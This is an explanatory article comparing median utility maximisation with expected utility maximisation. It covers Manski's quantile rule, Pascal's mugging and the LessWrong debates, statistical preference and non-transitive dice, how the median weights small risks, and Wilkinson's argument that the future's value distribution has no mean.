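# Maximising median utility instead of expected utility

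## Means, medians and the origin of the proposal

Median utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. An agent who follows it ranks each option by its median result, which the agent is about as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The standard rule in decision theory, expected utility maximisation, ranks options by a probability-weighted average instead. The two rules differ most on options with a tiny chance of an enormous result, because that chance can dominate the average but has little effect on the median. Economists have studied the median rule since the 1980s as one of a larger family of rules. Bloggers and forum writers proposed it again in the 2010s, apparently independently, and several of them wanted a way out of a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

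### One lottery, two summaries

In decision theory, a *lottery* (or gamble) is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The probabilities may be objective chances or the agent's degrees of belief. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here is a made-up lottery with five outcomes.

| Utility of the outcome | Probability | Chance of this much or less |
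|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 25% | 35% |
| 20 | 30% | 65% |
| 50 | 25% | 90% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% |

The *expected utility* is the sum of each utility multiplied by its probability: 0 + 2.5 + 6 + 12.5 + 20 = 41. Nearly half of that total comes from the one-in-ten chance of 200, and the agent ends up below 41 in 65% of cases.

To find the *median*, we order the outcomes from worst to best and add up their probabilities until the total reaches 50%. The total is 35% after the second outcome and 65% after the third, so the median is the third outcome, 20. More precisely, a median is a value that the outcome has at least a 50% chance of reaching and at least a 50% chance of not exceeding. If the agent can swap the lottery for a certain 30, an expected-utility maximiser keeps the lottery because its expected utility is 41, while a median maximiser takes the 30 because it is more than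 the median of 20.

A lottery can have more than one median. If 15 points of probability move from the third outcome to the second, the cumulative probability reaches exactly 50% at a utility of 10, and every number from 10 to 20 is a median. The usual convention picks the lowest, here 10, which agrees with the general definition used by the economist Charles Manski. His *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986) defines the *quantile* for a number *t* between 0 and 1 as the lowest value that the outcome has at least probability *t* of not exceeding. The median is the case *t* = 0.5. In the original table the 0.25-quantile is 10 and the 0.9-quantile is 50. In the comments under the blog post *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* (2013), the blogger instead took the *highest* utility that one has at least an even chance of reaching, which makes 20 the median of the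 altered lottery. The two conventions differ only when the probabilities split at exactly one half.

There is another difference between the two summaries, and it matters more than ties do. Suppose somebody re-scores every outcome in the table by taking the square root of its utility. Better outcomes still get higher scores. The lottery's median outcome is the same outcome as before, now with a score of about 4.5, and it still loses to the certain option, whose score is now about 5.5. But the lottery's average is now about 5.3, so the expected-utility maximiser changes sides and takes the certain option too. Manski proved the general version: any re-scoring that keeps the order of outcomes leaves a quantile maximiser's choices where they were. The median rule is in this sense *ordinal*. It needs to know which outcomes are better than which, and never by how much. (When two of the outcomes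 are a lost umbrella and a lost leg, that is a good deal less to ask.)

Expected utility needs numbers whose sizes mean something. The best-known account of where such numbers come from is a theorem.

### Where the numbers come from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries and places four conditions on them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states in roughly this form:

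- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A with C otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of B with C otherwise, whatever C may be. The converse holds as well.

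If an agent's preferences meet all four, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit are the same scale with different marks. (The median rule meets the first two conditions and breaks the other two.)

The theorist starts with the agent's preferences and constructs utilities whose averages match them, rather than starting with utilities and telling the agent to average them. Vaniver (2015) illustrates this in *Vaniver comments on Open thread, Mar. 2*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. Suppose outcome A has utility 0 and outcome C has utility 2. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B has utility 1, the average of 0 and 2. Giving a new outcome, D, a utility of 4 implies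 that the agent would be just as happy with C for certain as with an even chance of A or D, and just as happy with B for certain as with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of D. If either is false, 4 is the wrong utility for D.

On this construction, "rational agents maximise expected utility" is another way of saying that rational preferences obey the four axioms. It isn't advice about how to treat a quantity the agent already cares about.

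Many people do use the word "utility" for such a quantity, though. They mean how good an outcome is, measured without reference to gambles, for example by strength of desire or the number of lives saved. Philosophers are similarly divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that a utility function is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Others take it to measure something real, and some of them think an agent can learn about it from sources other than choices, such as introspection. Anyone who thinks of utility in this second way can reasonably ask why one should average it rather than take the median.

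### Pascal's mugging

The case that prompted the question comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with that many levels. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

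The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the agent has to put some probability on the story, and reasonable-looking ways of setting probabilities don't make it small enough. Yudkowsky works with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in the shortest program describing a hypothesis halves its prior probability. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, so the threat can grow enormously while its probability barely drops. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent who counts each life equally and maximises the expectation seems bound to pay. Worse, everything else such an agent does will depend on slight differences between minute probabilities of this kind.

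*Pascal's Mugging*, the LessWrong wiki entry by Ruby and Multicore, calls the case a finite analogue of Pascal's wager. Its finite stakes make it harder to answer. One can answer the original wager by pointing to the many possible gods and arguing that their infinite rewards and punishments cancel. There is no reason for large finite numbers to cancel exactly, and whatever is left over will still be huge. Yudkowsky had no solution and left the problem open to his readers. Two years later, Nick Bostrom introduced it to the philosophy journals in an *Analysis* article also titled *Pascal's mugging*.

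Most replies have disputed the inputs to the calculation. Some dispute the probabilities. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) offers a "many muggers" response, modelled on the many gods objection, that stays within classical decision theory. Others put a ceiling on utility, so that no threat can be bad enough to make up for its improbability. The LessWrong user Houshalter (2015) objects to both moves in *Against Expected Utility*, holding that the probability of an event shouldn't depend on what the agent wants and that a ceiling on utility addresses the wrong problem. If utility flattens out near 1,000 lives, so that saving 2,000 people counts for only 0.001% more than saving 1,000, the agent will refuse a 99% chance of saving 2,000 if it comes with a 1% risk of losing the 1,000. The agent therefore turns down a prize that isn't improbable at all.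 One commenter replied that the ceiling in the example was far too low. A higher ceiling does confine the problem to stakes that hardly anyone meets, but it also leaves the agent open to muggers whose threats are less probable.

What remains is the averaging itself. Swap it for the median and the mugger goes away with nothing, however large a number he names.

### From economics to LessWrong

In a 1986 working paper, published as a journal article in 1988, Manski looked for interesting models of rational choice whose predictions depended only on the order of outcomes. His work was unrelated to the mugging cases. He found two such models. An agent could maximise a fixed quantile of utility, such as the median, or the probability of doing better than a fixed threshold. Manski traced the threshold rule back to Cramér in 1930 and wrote that the quantile rule appeared to be new. He found the atmosphere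 around expected utility "highly charged" and included several disclaimers because he was wary of the reception. He didn't think the quantile rule was better than expected utility, had not devised it to explain the known failures of expected utility as a description of behaviour, and offered no axioms for it. He used a loose standard of rationality, under which any pattern of choice counts as rational if it fits some preference ordering over probability distributions.

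*Median Expectation & Robust Utility* took the idea from statistics. A week earlier, the same blog had discussed robust methods, which reduce the influence of outliers. A single extreme value can shift a mean by any amount, but its effect on a median is limited. Since the "expected" in expected utility is a mean, the post suggested replacing it with a median. It called the result "robust utility theory" and used it to reject a religious version of the mugging. It also addressed the objection that median maximisers do worse on average. They do, but this counts against them only if the average is what matters, and expected-utility maximisers do badly by the median standard. The blogger didn't claim to know how much of ordinary utility theory would survive the change.

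Commenters on LessWrong had also discussed judging a choice by its typical outcome, again with the mugger in mind. In March 2015 Houshalter asked in an open thread there why people didn't use "median expected utility", and argued about it at length with Vaniver. That September, after some questions from Kaj Sotala, Stuart Armstrong wrote the most detailed version. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong (2015) wrote that a "median maximiser will expect to win", whereas a mean maximiser "will win in expectation". He had the agent choose one policy, a complete plan for every situation that may arise, and argued that if the plan included enough decisions, the two rules would recommend much the same things. Houshalter's *Against Expected Utility* followed on 23 September.

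The proposal was poorly received. Houshalter had written that expected utility is optimal only as the number of bets goes to infinity, and had used "number of lives saved" as the utility. A user called VincentYu, the first to reply, said that both rested on a confusion. In the theorem's sense, an agent's utility function is by definition the function whose expectation the agent maximises. This has nothing to do with repeated bets, and one can't simply use lives saved as the utility and expect the theorem to apply. Another commenter likewise said that a function obtained by declaring value proportional to lives differs from the theorem's utility function. Houshalter answered that he understood the theorem and was objecting to it, in particular to independence, and that his critics could call his quantity a "value function" if the word "utility" bothered them.

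Vaniver had argued this more forcefully in March. The theorem covers a single bet, so an argument about the long run doesn't apply to it. Nor does the fact that the number 4 exists mean that some outcome has a utility of 4, with the agent willing to accept the gambles this implies. The same is true of 3↑↑↑↑3. Someone who wouldn't trade a good life for a tiny chance of something vast assigns no outcome so large a utility, and expected utility theory will respect those preferences. Vaniver thought the mugger's victim had simply written down the wrong utilities. Houshalter called this circular. He saw no reason to think that maximising the expected value of *any* utility function would lead to good choices.

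The critics are right about the theorem, I think most readers of it would agree, 

and nothing in it tells anyone to value lives in strict proportion and then pay the mugger. The long-run argument that Houshalter attacked is a real one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it fell somewhat out of favour as the realist reading of utility waned, so he was aiming at a defence that his opponents didn't use.

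The definitional objection is much weaker against the median rule. A commenter on the 2013 blog post had already raised it against that rule, arguing that the theorem encodes preferences as numbers meant for averaging, so it seems backwards to use them any other way. The blogger replied that the median can be found without the numbers. Both rules extend preferences between certain outcomes to gambles, and *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* does this using only the ranking of those outcomes. Someone can therefore accept everything VincentYu wrote about the word "utility" and still rank lotteries by their medians. They would have to give up independence and continuity, but whether that is a mistake can't be settled by a definition.

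## What "best in most possible worlds" can mean

If no definition can settle the matter, the median rule needs an argument in its favour. *Against Expected Utility* defends it by saying that a median maximiser only cares that it "does the best in most possible worlds". Houshalter reaches this by asking which method does best most often over a finite number of bets, and answers that it is median utility, but this isn't true in general. At least three rules fit the quoted phrase, and they can recommend different options.

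- *The median rule*: choose the option with the highest median utility.
- *Statistical preference*: choose X over Y if X turns out better than Y in more than half of the possible worlds, weighting each world by its probability.
- *The target rule*, which is Manski's threshold rule: choose the option with the best chance of exceeding a fixed level of utility, the target.

The name "statistical preference" comes from the mathematics of comparing random quantities. *Multivariate winning probabilities* (Montes, Montes and De Baets, 2018) defines the winning probability of X over Y as P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y), so a tie counts as half a win for each. The agent strictly prefers X if the winning probability is above one half.

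All three rules are ordinal. The median rule and the target rule depend only on each option's separate probabilities, while statistical preference also depends on which result of X goes with which result of Y. Taken literally, Houshalter's phrase describes statistical preference, because doing best in a world means doing better than the alternative would have done in that same world.

### A higher median that usually loses

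In a made-up example, option A gives a utility of 3 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. Option B, independently of A, gives a utility of 2 with probability 0.51 and 10 otherwise. The median of A is 3 and the median of B is 2, so a median maximiser takes A.

| A pays | B pays | Probability | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 26.01% | A |
| 3 | 10 | 24.99% | B |
| 0 | 2 | 24.99% | B |
| 0 | 10 | 24.01% | B |

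B pays more about 74% of the time, so the median rule, which picks the other option, gets the better outcome about 26% of the time. This is a counterexample to the claim, made by a commenter defending the rule under *Median utility rather than mean?*, that "Median utility will get you better outcomes at least 50% of the time".

If options A and B are independent and A has the higher median, B beats A less than 75% of the time. A has a better than even chance of exceeding B's median, and B has at least an even chance of not exceeding it. Because the options are independent, both happen together more than a quarter of the time, and A wins whenever they do.

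If the payoffs aren't independent, there is no such limit. Suppose one draw from 100 numbered tickets determines both payoffs. A pays 3 on tickets 1 to 51 and nothing on the others, while B pays 10 on tickets 1 to 49 and 2 on the others. Each option still pays the same amounts with the same probabilities, so the median maximiser still takes A, but A is now better only on tickets 50 and 51. If there were a million tickets, with A paying 3 on 500,001 of them and B paying 2 on 500,001, A could be better on just two. These cases are counterexamples to Houshalter's further claim that a median maximiser won't ever trade away utility in most of its possible worlds for the sake of very unlikely ones.

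A gives the agent at least 3 at least half the time, and B does not. This guarantee describes A's results without comparing them to what B would have given.

Averages don't have this problem, because the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages. An expected-utility maximiser will reach the same verdict whether it scores A and B separately or averages the gap between them across worlds. With medians, the two methods can disagree. When A and B are independent, the median of A − B is −2, although A's median is 1 higher than B's. *The behavioral meaning of the median* (Couso, Moral and Sánchez, 2015) connects statistical preference to the sign of the median of X − Y. According to *The Sign Test, Paired Data, and Asymmetric Dependence* (Hutson and Yu, 2023), statistics textbooks often wrongly present the sign test, which counts how many paired differences are positive,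 as a test of whether two medians differ.

### Against a certain payoff

The claim does hold when one option is certain. If a gamble's median is above the certain payoff, the gamble has a better than even chance of paying more. If its median is below, the certain payoff is better at least half the time. The agent who gave up a lottery with a median of 20 for a certain 30 does better in 65% of cases. Pascal's mugging is close to this kind of choice, since someone who walks away keeps five dollars and almost certainly loses nothing by doing so.

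This does not give a general argument for the median. Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes and wants the one more likely to give the better result. For every pairing of a result from one box with a result from the other, the agent adds the pairing's probability if the first box wins and subtracts it if the first box loses. If the second box holds a known sum of money, the total changes sign when that sum passes the median of the first box, so each box is worth its median in cash. But when both boxes are uncertain, the one with the higher cash value can be less likely to give the better result.

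The last step is the mistake. A beats a guaranteed payoff of 2.5 in 51% of cases, and that payoff beats B in 51% of cases, but B beats A in 74% of cases when the two are independent. Pricing the boxes in cash and then comparing the prices assumes that whatever beats 2.5 also beats anything that 2.5 beats. Whenever the option with the higher median loses to its rival in most worlds, any guaranteed payoff between the two medians forms a cycle like this one with the two options, exact ties aside.

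### Majorities that go round in a circle

Replacing the median with statistical preference, which does favour whichever of two options is better in most possible worlds, would not remove the circular preferences, because statistical preference is what produces them. They can arise even when no option has a certain payoff, as in the following example with three options and three equally likely worlds.

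| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Y beats X in worlds 1 and 2, Z beats Y in worlds 1 and 3, and X beats Z in worlds 2 and 3. An agent who follows statistical preference will therefore swap X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X again. A median maximiser is indifferent among the three because each has a median of 2. Ranking options by a single number can't produce a cycle of preferences.

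The three options have the same distribution, since each pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) gives another example, in which one variable is strictly preferred to a second with the same distribution. The preferred option can even have the worse distribution. If we add 0.1 to every payoff of X, Y still pays more than X in two worlds out of three, but X now *stochastically dominates* Y, meaning that X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given level and more likely to exceed some levels.

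If we treat each world as a voter, this is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet found in majority voting in the eighteenth century. Voter 1 ranks Z above Y above X, voter 2 ranks Y above X above Z, and voter 3 ranks X above Z above Y. Two of the three voters prefer Y to X, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Z. Montes, Pérez-Fernández and De Baets (2024), in *A correspondence between methods for ranking elements of a poset and stochastic orderings*, recall their earlier result that Condorcet's method is equivalent to statistical preference, while the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, is equivalent to comparing expected values. They call the lack of transitivity the main drawback of statistical preference.

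Circles also arise when the options are independent, as with non-transitive dice, which Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, trace through the puzzle writer Martin Gardner to the statistician Bradley Efron. *Multivariate winning probabilities* has a set of three:

| Die | Faces | Lowest median | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 4, 15, 16, 17 | 4 | 9.33 | the second die, with probability 5/9 |
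| Second | 2, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 11 | 10.33 | the third die, with probability 25/36 |
| Third | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 18 | 7 | 8.83 | the first die, with probability 7/12 |

The second die has both the highest median and the highest average, and it loses to the first. (Somebody who used the highest median instead of the lowest would pick the first die, whose medians run all the way from 4 to 15.)

For three independent options that beat one another in a circle, Rubinstein and Segal give an upper bound of (√5 − 1)/2, about 61.8%, on the smallest of the three winning probabilities. If the options are not independent, the maximum is two thirds, because no single world can satisfy more than two of the three comparisons. X, Y and Z reach this maximum, since each wins two thirds of the time.

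For some familiar distributions, the circles disappear. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) proves this for independent normal variables, which have bell-shaped distributions. The difference between two of them is also normal and is centred on the difference between their means, so X beats Y more than half the time exactly when X has the higher mean, whatever their spreads. A normal variable's mean is also its median, so the median rule, statistical preference and the comparison of averages all agree here. They disagree only when gambles are skewed or lumpy, and the gambles in the mugging debate are extremely skewed.

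Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, argue that preferences that form a circle can be reasonable. They describe a fund manager who rewards whichever broker's portfolio earns the most over a year. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, portfolio B yields $3 million for certain, and portfolio C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. All three have an expected yield of $3 million. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who knew the first two facts and trusted transitivity would choose A over C and have the smaller chance of the reward. The median rule also favours A over C, since the medians of A, B and C are $4 million, $3 million and $2 million. Butler and Pogrebna cite one author who called such preferences unreasonable and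 others who disagreed, and they side with the others, partly because firms do offer rewards like this.

They are right about the broker, but the broker's aim is to win rather than to get a large yield, and what counts as winning changes with the rival. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) makes the same distinction: comparing options by their chance of winning suits a game in which the higher score wins and the margin is irrelevant, but it is unreliable once the size of the difference matters. When the outcomes are numbers of lives saved, the margin matters, and there is no rival to beat because the other option is only something the agent might have done instead.

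Statistical preference can also be treated as a theory of how people compare options. *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) derives it from four axioms and relates it to regret theory, in which a person's satisfaction with a result depends partly on what the rejected option would have given them. This makes the preference understandable, but it doesn't settle which of X, Y and Z to take when all three are on offer.

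Montes, Montes and De Baets suggest comparing the whole set of options at once and choosing the one most likely to come out on top. With their dice this is the first die, which has the highest roll of the three about 42% of the time, against 35% for the second and 24% for the third. None of the dice is best in *most* worlds, and often no option is when there are several. The ranking within any given set has no circles, but adding a losing option can change it. In another of their examples, X beats Y with probability 0.55. They then add Z, which loses to both in pairwise contests but acts as what election reformers would call a spoiler. Z ties with X for first place in the world where X had been winning alone, so Y becomes the option most likely to come out on top, with 45% against 35% for X.

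### Aiming at a target

The target rule never ranks options in a circle, and adding an option never changes how it ranks the others, because each option's score is its own chance of exceeding the target. Manski calls this chance the option's "utility mass". He reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 observation that the rule is a special case of expected utility. If every outcome above the target has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, an option's expected utility equals its chance of exceeding the target.

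The choice then depends on the target. Between the first A and B, an agent with a target of 1 takes B, which is certain to exceed it. An agent with a target of 2 takes A, which has a 51% chance of exceeding it, compared with 49% for B. An agent with a target of 5 takes B, because A never yields that much.

The median rule fixes the probability at one half and maximises the level, while the target rule fixes the level and maximises the probability. By a lemma of Manski's, one option has a higher median than another exactly when there is some level that the first has a better than even chance of exceeding and the second does not. For A and B, that level is 2. So whenever two options have unequal medians, the median rule agrees with the target rule for *some* target, but that target changes from one pair of options to the next and isn't chosen for its importance.

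In Manski's search example, a person pays for a number of independent offers all at once and keeps the best. Suppose, with invented figures, that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and cost 5 each. A median maximiser buys three, for a median of about 64 after costs. Someone who needs at least 30 after costs buys six, for a 95% chance of getting it. Someone who needs at least 80 buys only two, for a 19% chance, because the cost of a third offer would lower that chance by more than the extra draw would raise it. Someone who maximises the average does equally well with three or four.

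With a target of 30, a guaranteed 31 and a guaranteed 100 are equally good. Manski thought such broad indifference clearly unreasonable and suggested using a sequence of further targets to break ties. The rule makes good sense for someone who will lose their house unless they repay a debt by Friday. Houshalter's agent wants to save as many lives as possible, so it has no number that separates success from failure and would have to invent one.

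## How the median treats improbable outcomes

The median rule needs no such number. Because it is ordinal, it also depends only on which side of the median an outcome is on, not how far away it is.

The five-outcome lottery from the start has a median of 20 and an expected utility of 41. If the top prize rises from 200 to 200 million, the expected utility rises to about 20 million, but the median is still 20. Replacing the 25% chance of 10 with a 25% chance of 0 doesn't change the median either, because it can change only when probability moves from one side of it to the other. In a lottery with so few outcomes, even that may not be enough. Here, 15 percentage points have to move from 20 or better to something worse before the median drops to 10.

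### A single mugging

Suppose a stranger asks an agent for five dollars and promises something worth a vast sum in return. The agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger will deliver. If we measure utility in dollars for simplicity, refusing has a guaranteed utility of 0.

| Promised payoff | Mean if the agent pays | Median if the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | −4 | −5 |
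| 10 trillion | 5 | −5 |
| 1,000 trillion | 995 | −5 |
| 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁸ | −5 |

The mean from paying passes zero once the promise exceeds five trillion, and then grows without limit. In Yudkowsky's story the probability shrinks as the promise grows, but too slowly to prevent this. The median from paying is a loss of five dollars, however large the promise. If the stranger makes a threat instead, paying costs five dollars for certain and refusing has a median of 0, however horrible the threat. To persuade a median maximiser, the mugger would have to become far more believable.

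### Everything below one half

In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter wrote that median utility approximates expected utility for most things, but that "for very very small risks, it will ignore them". This is true of the mugging, but the rule also ignores much larger risks. When an agent compares a certain option with a gamble with two possible outcomes, the rule ignores whichever outcome of the gamble has a probability below one half.

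The LessWrong user AlexMennen, who argued with Armstrong under *Median utility rather than mean?*, gave the example of a button that has a 49% chance of killing whoever presses it and otherwise pays them $5. The median result of pressing it is $5, so a median maximiser with no other decisions to make will press it. Another commenter there, Lumifer, imagined a policy that could produce one pony, two ponies, or a universe converted to paperclips. If these outcomes are equally likely, the median is one pony.

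When an outcome's probability is above one half, the rule makes the opposite mistake and treats the outcome as certain. An agent who is 51% sure that the mugger will keep his word will pay $5 for a promised $6, and lose $1.94 on average. In the comments under *Median Expectation & Robust Utility*, the blogger called 50% "always a tip-over point".

In all of these gambles, nothing else is at stake. But most people who face a small risk are already unsure how the rest of their affairs will turn out. In that case the median rule does give the small risk some weight, so Houshalter's statement is wrong in the other direction.

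### How much a small risk counts

Let F(x) be the chance that the agent ends up with x or worse. Now add a disaster. With probability *e* the agent gets an outcome worse than all the others, and otherwise everything goes as it would have gone anyway. The chance of x or worse becomes *e* + (1 − *e*)F(x). The new median is the x at which this equals 0.5, which means that

F(x) = (0.5 − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

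If a gamble is given a probability *e*, below one half, of a disaster worse than all its original outcomes, its median moves down to the (0.5 − *e*)/(1 − *e*) quantile of the original distribution, no matter how bad the disaster is.

A disaster with a small probability *e* lowers the median by about *e*/2 in rank among the original outcomes. It takes its probability evenly from all the original outcomes, and half of that probability was already below the median, so only the other half moves from above the median to below it. With a 1% disaster, the old median becomes the 50.5% quantile of the new distribution. *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* uses this relation in its proofs. Dividing the fall in rank by *f*, the probability density at the median, gives a fall in outcome of approximately *e*/(2*f*). For a normal distribution, *f* is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation,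 so the median falls by about 1.25 × *e* × the standard deviation.

The influence function measures the rate at which a summary statistic changes as a small amount of probability moves to a given point. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives the median's influence function as −1/(2*f*) for points at or below the median and +1/(2*f*) for points above it, where *f* is the probability density at the median. A small chance of a very good outcome therefore has limited weight, as does a small chance of a very bad one.

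Suppose a freelance translator's income next year is normally distributed with a median of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. She ranks her own death below any income.

| Chance of death | New median, as a quantile of the old distribution | Fall in standard deviations | Fall in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.013 | 127 |
| 10% | 44.4% | 0.14 | 1,400 |
| 25% | 33.3% | 0.43 | 4,300 |
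| 49% | 1.96% | 2.06 | 20,600 |

As a median maximiser, she would pay up to $127 to remove a 1% risk of death. She would pay the same to remove a 1% risk of human extinction, if she also ranks that below any income. She would pay as much to remove a 1% risk of earning exactly $49,000, because all outcomes below the new median count equally.

The simple approximation is no longer useful at a 49% chance of death, where it gives a fall of about $6,100, less than a third of the true figure. The exact quantile is 1/51. AlexMennen noted that with a 49% chance of death, the agent is alive in the median outcome but worse off than in all but 1/51 of the scenarios in which they survive. (The comment has "die" where it must mean "survive".) The median is still an income, though almost at the bottom of the translator's range. Even a 49.9999% chance of death lowers it by only about $46,000. Once the chance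 passes one half, the median outcome is death. AlexMennen called this a "weird discontinuity around 50%" and complained that the rule undervalues protection against any loss that is large compared with the agent's other uncertainty.

Statisticians value this behaviour. *Projection depth for functional data* (2026) defines an estimator's breakdown point as the largest fraction of contaminated data it can tolerate before it becomes arbitrarily unreliable. The ordinary median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for estimators of a distribution's location. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the sample median's error when the uncontaminated data are normal. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the bound is proportional to the contaminated fraction when that fraction is below a fifth. As the fraction approaches one half, the bound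 goes to infinity, but only as the square root of a logarithm.

Statisticians want this protection because contamination, such as a mistyped extra zero or a reading from a failed sensor, isn't part of what they are trying to measure. The translator's death, however, is one of the things that may happen to her, and the statistical case for robustness gives her no reason to care less about it. Lumifer made much the same point to Armstrong, saying that robustness means indifference to outliers and that it isn't clear one wants this where utility is concerned.

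### When the density at the median is low or lumpy

The weight of a small risk depends on *f*, which describes only how the agent's ordinary prospects are spread around the median. If little probability lies there, a small risk can count for far too much. Suppose a contractor has a 50.1% chance of winning a job worth $100,000 and will otherwise earn $20,000. Her median income is $100,000. Now add a 1% chance that she falls ill and earns $20,000 whether or not she wins the job. The total chance of the lower income rises from 49.9% to 50.4%, and her median drops to $20,000. She would give up almost $80,000 to remove the risk of illness, though it lowers her expected income by about $400.

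If a lot of probability is exactly at the median, a small risk may not affect the median at all. The median of the five-outcome lottery stays at 20 until the chance of an added disaster reaches about 23%. In the extreme case of a certain payoff, all the probability is at one point, so the median doesn't change until the chance of disaster reaches 50%. The agent who met the mugger with nothing else at stake was in this position.

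If the translator meets him, her uncertainty about other things gives his offer a little weight. At one chance in a trillion, she would pay him at most slightly over a millionth of a cent, whatever he promises, so she still wouldn't give him the five dollars.

### Prospects with no average

Every prospect so far has had a mean to compare with its median, but some prospects have no mean. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, whose density at *v* is 1/(π(1 + *v*²)). Its graph is a symmetrical hump centred on 0, and Lumifer remarked that anyone who had taken one undergraduate statistics course would call it a bell curve.

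The average has no definite value, although it looks as though it should be 0. The positive outcomes up to a limit A contribute ln(1 + A²)/(2π) to the average, which is about 2.2 when A is a thousand and 4.4 when A is a million, and grows without limit. The negative outcomes contribute the same amount with a minus sign, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. If we cut off both tails at the same distance from 0, the average is 0. If we always cut off the upper tail twice as far out as the lower one, the average approaches 0.22 as the cut-offs move outward.

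A Cauchy distribution centred on 0 has no mean, but its median is 0 because half the probability lies on each side. If every outcome improves by 3, the median becomes 3, so a median maximiser prefers the improved version. Armstrong counted this among the rule's advantages. A commenter called Irgy replied that if we know the world should have a mean, the Cauchy distribution is the wrong model of it.

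In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution with no mean for the total moral value of the future. His argument concerns people who hold that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in its lives, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

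He starts with a simple argument. Somebody might one day play a game with moral stakes and no mean payoff, such as the Pasadena game, which pays 2ⁿ/*n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, as a gain when *n* is odd and a loss when it is even. Its expected value would be the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, whose total depends on the order of its terms. If there is any chance at all of such a game, the overall distribution of outcomes has no mean either. He doesn't find this argument conclusive, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game.

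Wilkinson's preferred argument uses a model of the distant future. In this model, life survives past the point where our evidence runs out, and spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can travel between them. (On the most widely accepted cosmological model, the expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant groups of galaxies in this way.) Each cluster may found another or die out, and founding another is at least as likely as dying out. The total value is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that has the same important properties, which he calls the Aquila game. Its density is *a*/(*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|) for positive constants *a* and *b*. Far out in the tails, a total a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded, so the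 probabilities decline much too slowly for a mean to exist.

Wilkinson's argument doesn't require this model to be true, because giving it any credence above zero is enough for our overall probability distribution to have the same problem. He accepts that endless growth may be impossible and that some catastrophe might strike every cluster at once, but doubts that we can completely rule out the alternatives. The problem remains even if future lives are more likely to be good than bad, because that makes the distribution lopsided without thinning its tails. Expected value theory alone then doesn't imply that saving a child's life today is better than doing nothing.

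Wilkinson gives several test cases for any theory meant to replace or extend expected value theory, and the median rule passes the first three. Two options with the same distribution have the same median. Saving a life adds the same amount to every outcome, and so to the median. Making future lives more likely to be good, given that humanity survives, also raises the median.

The fourth case is about reducing the risk of extinction, and here the rule does badly. Wilkinson simplifies by giving extinction a value of exactly 0. Suppose survival would bring a 60% chance of a positive total and a 40% chance of a negative one. The median is then exactly 0 unless the chance of survival is above five sixths, so raising that chance from 10% to 80% makes no difference to a median maximiser. Wilkinson thinks this increase is clearly an improvement if the future is more likely to be good than bad. If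 the value of extinction is uncertain, the probability is no longer concentrated at a single value and the chance of survival affects the median again, though only within limits set by that uncertainty.

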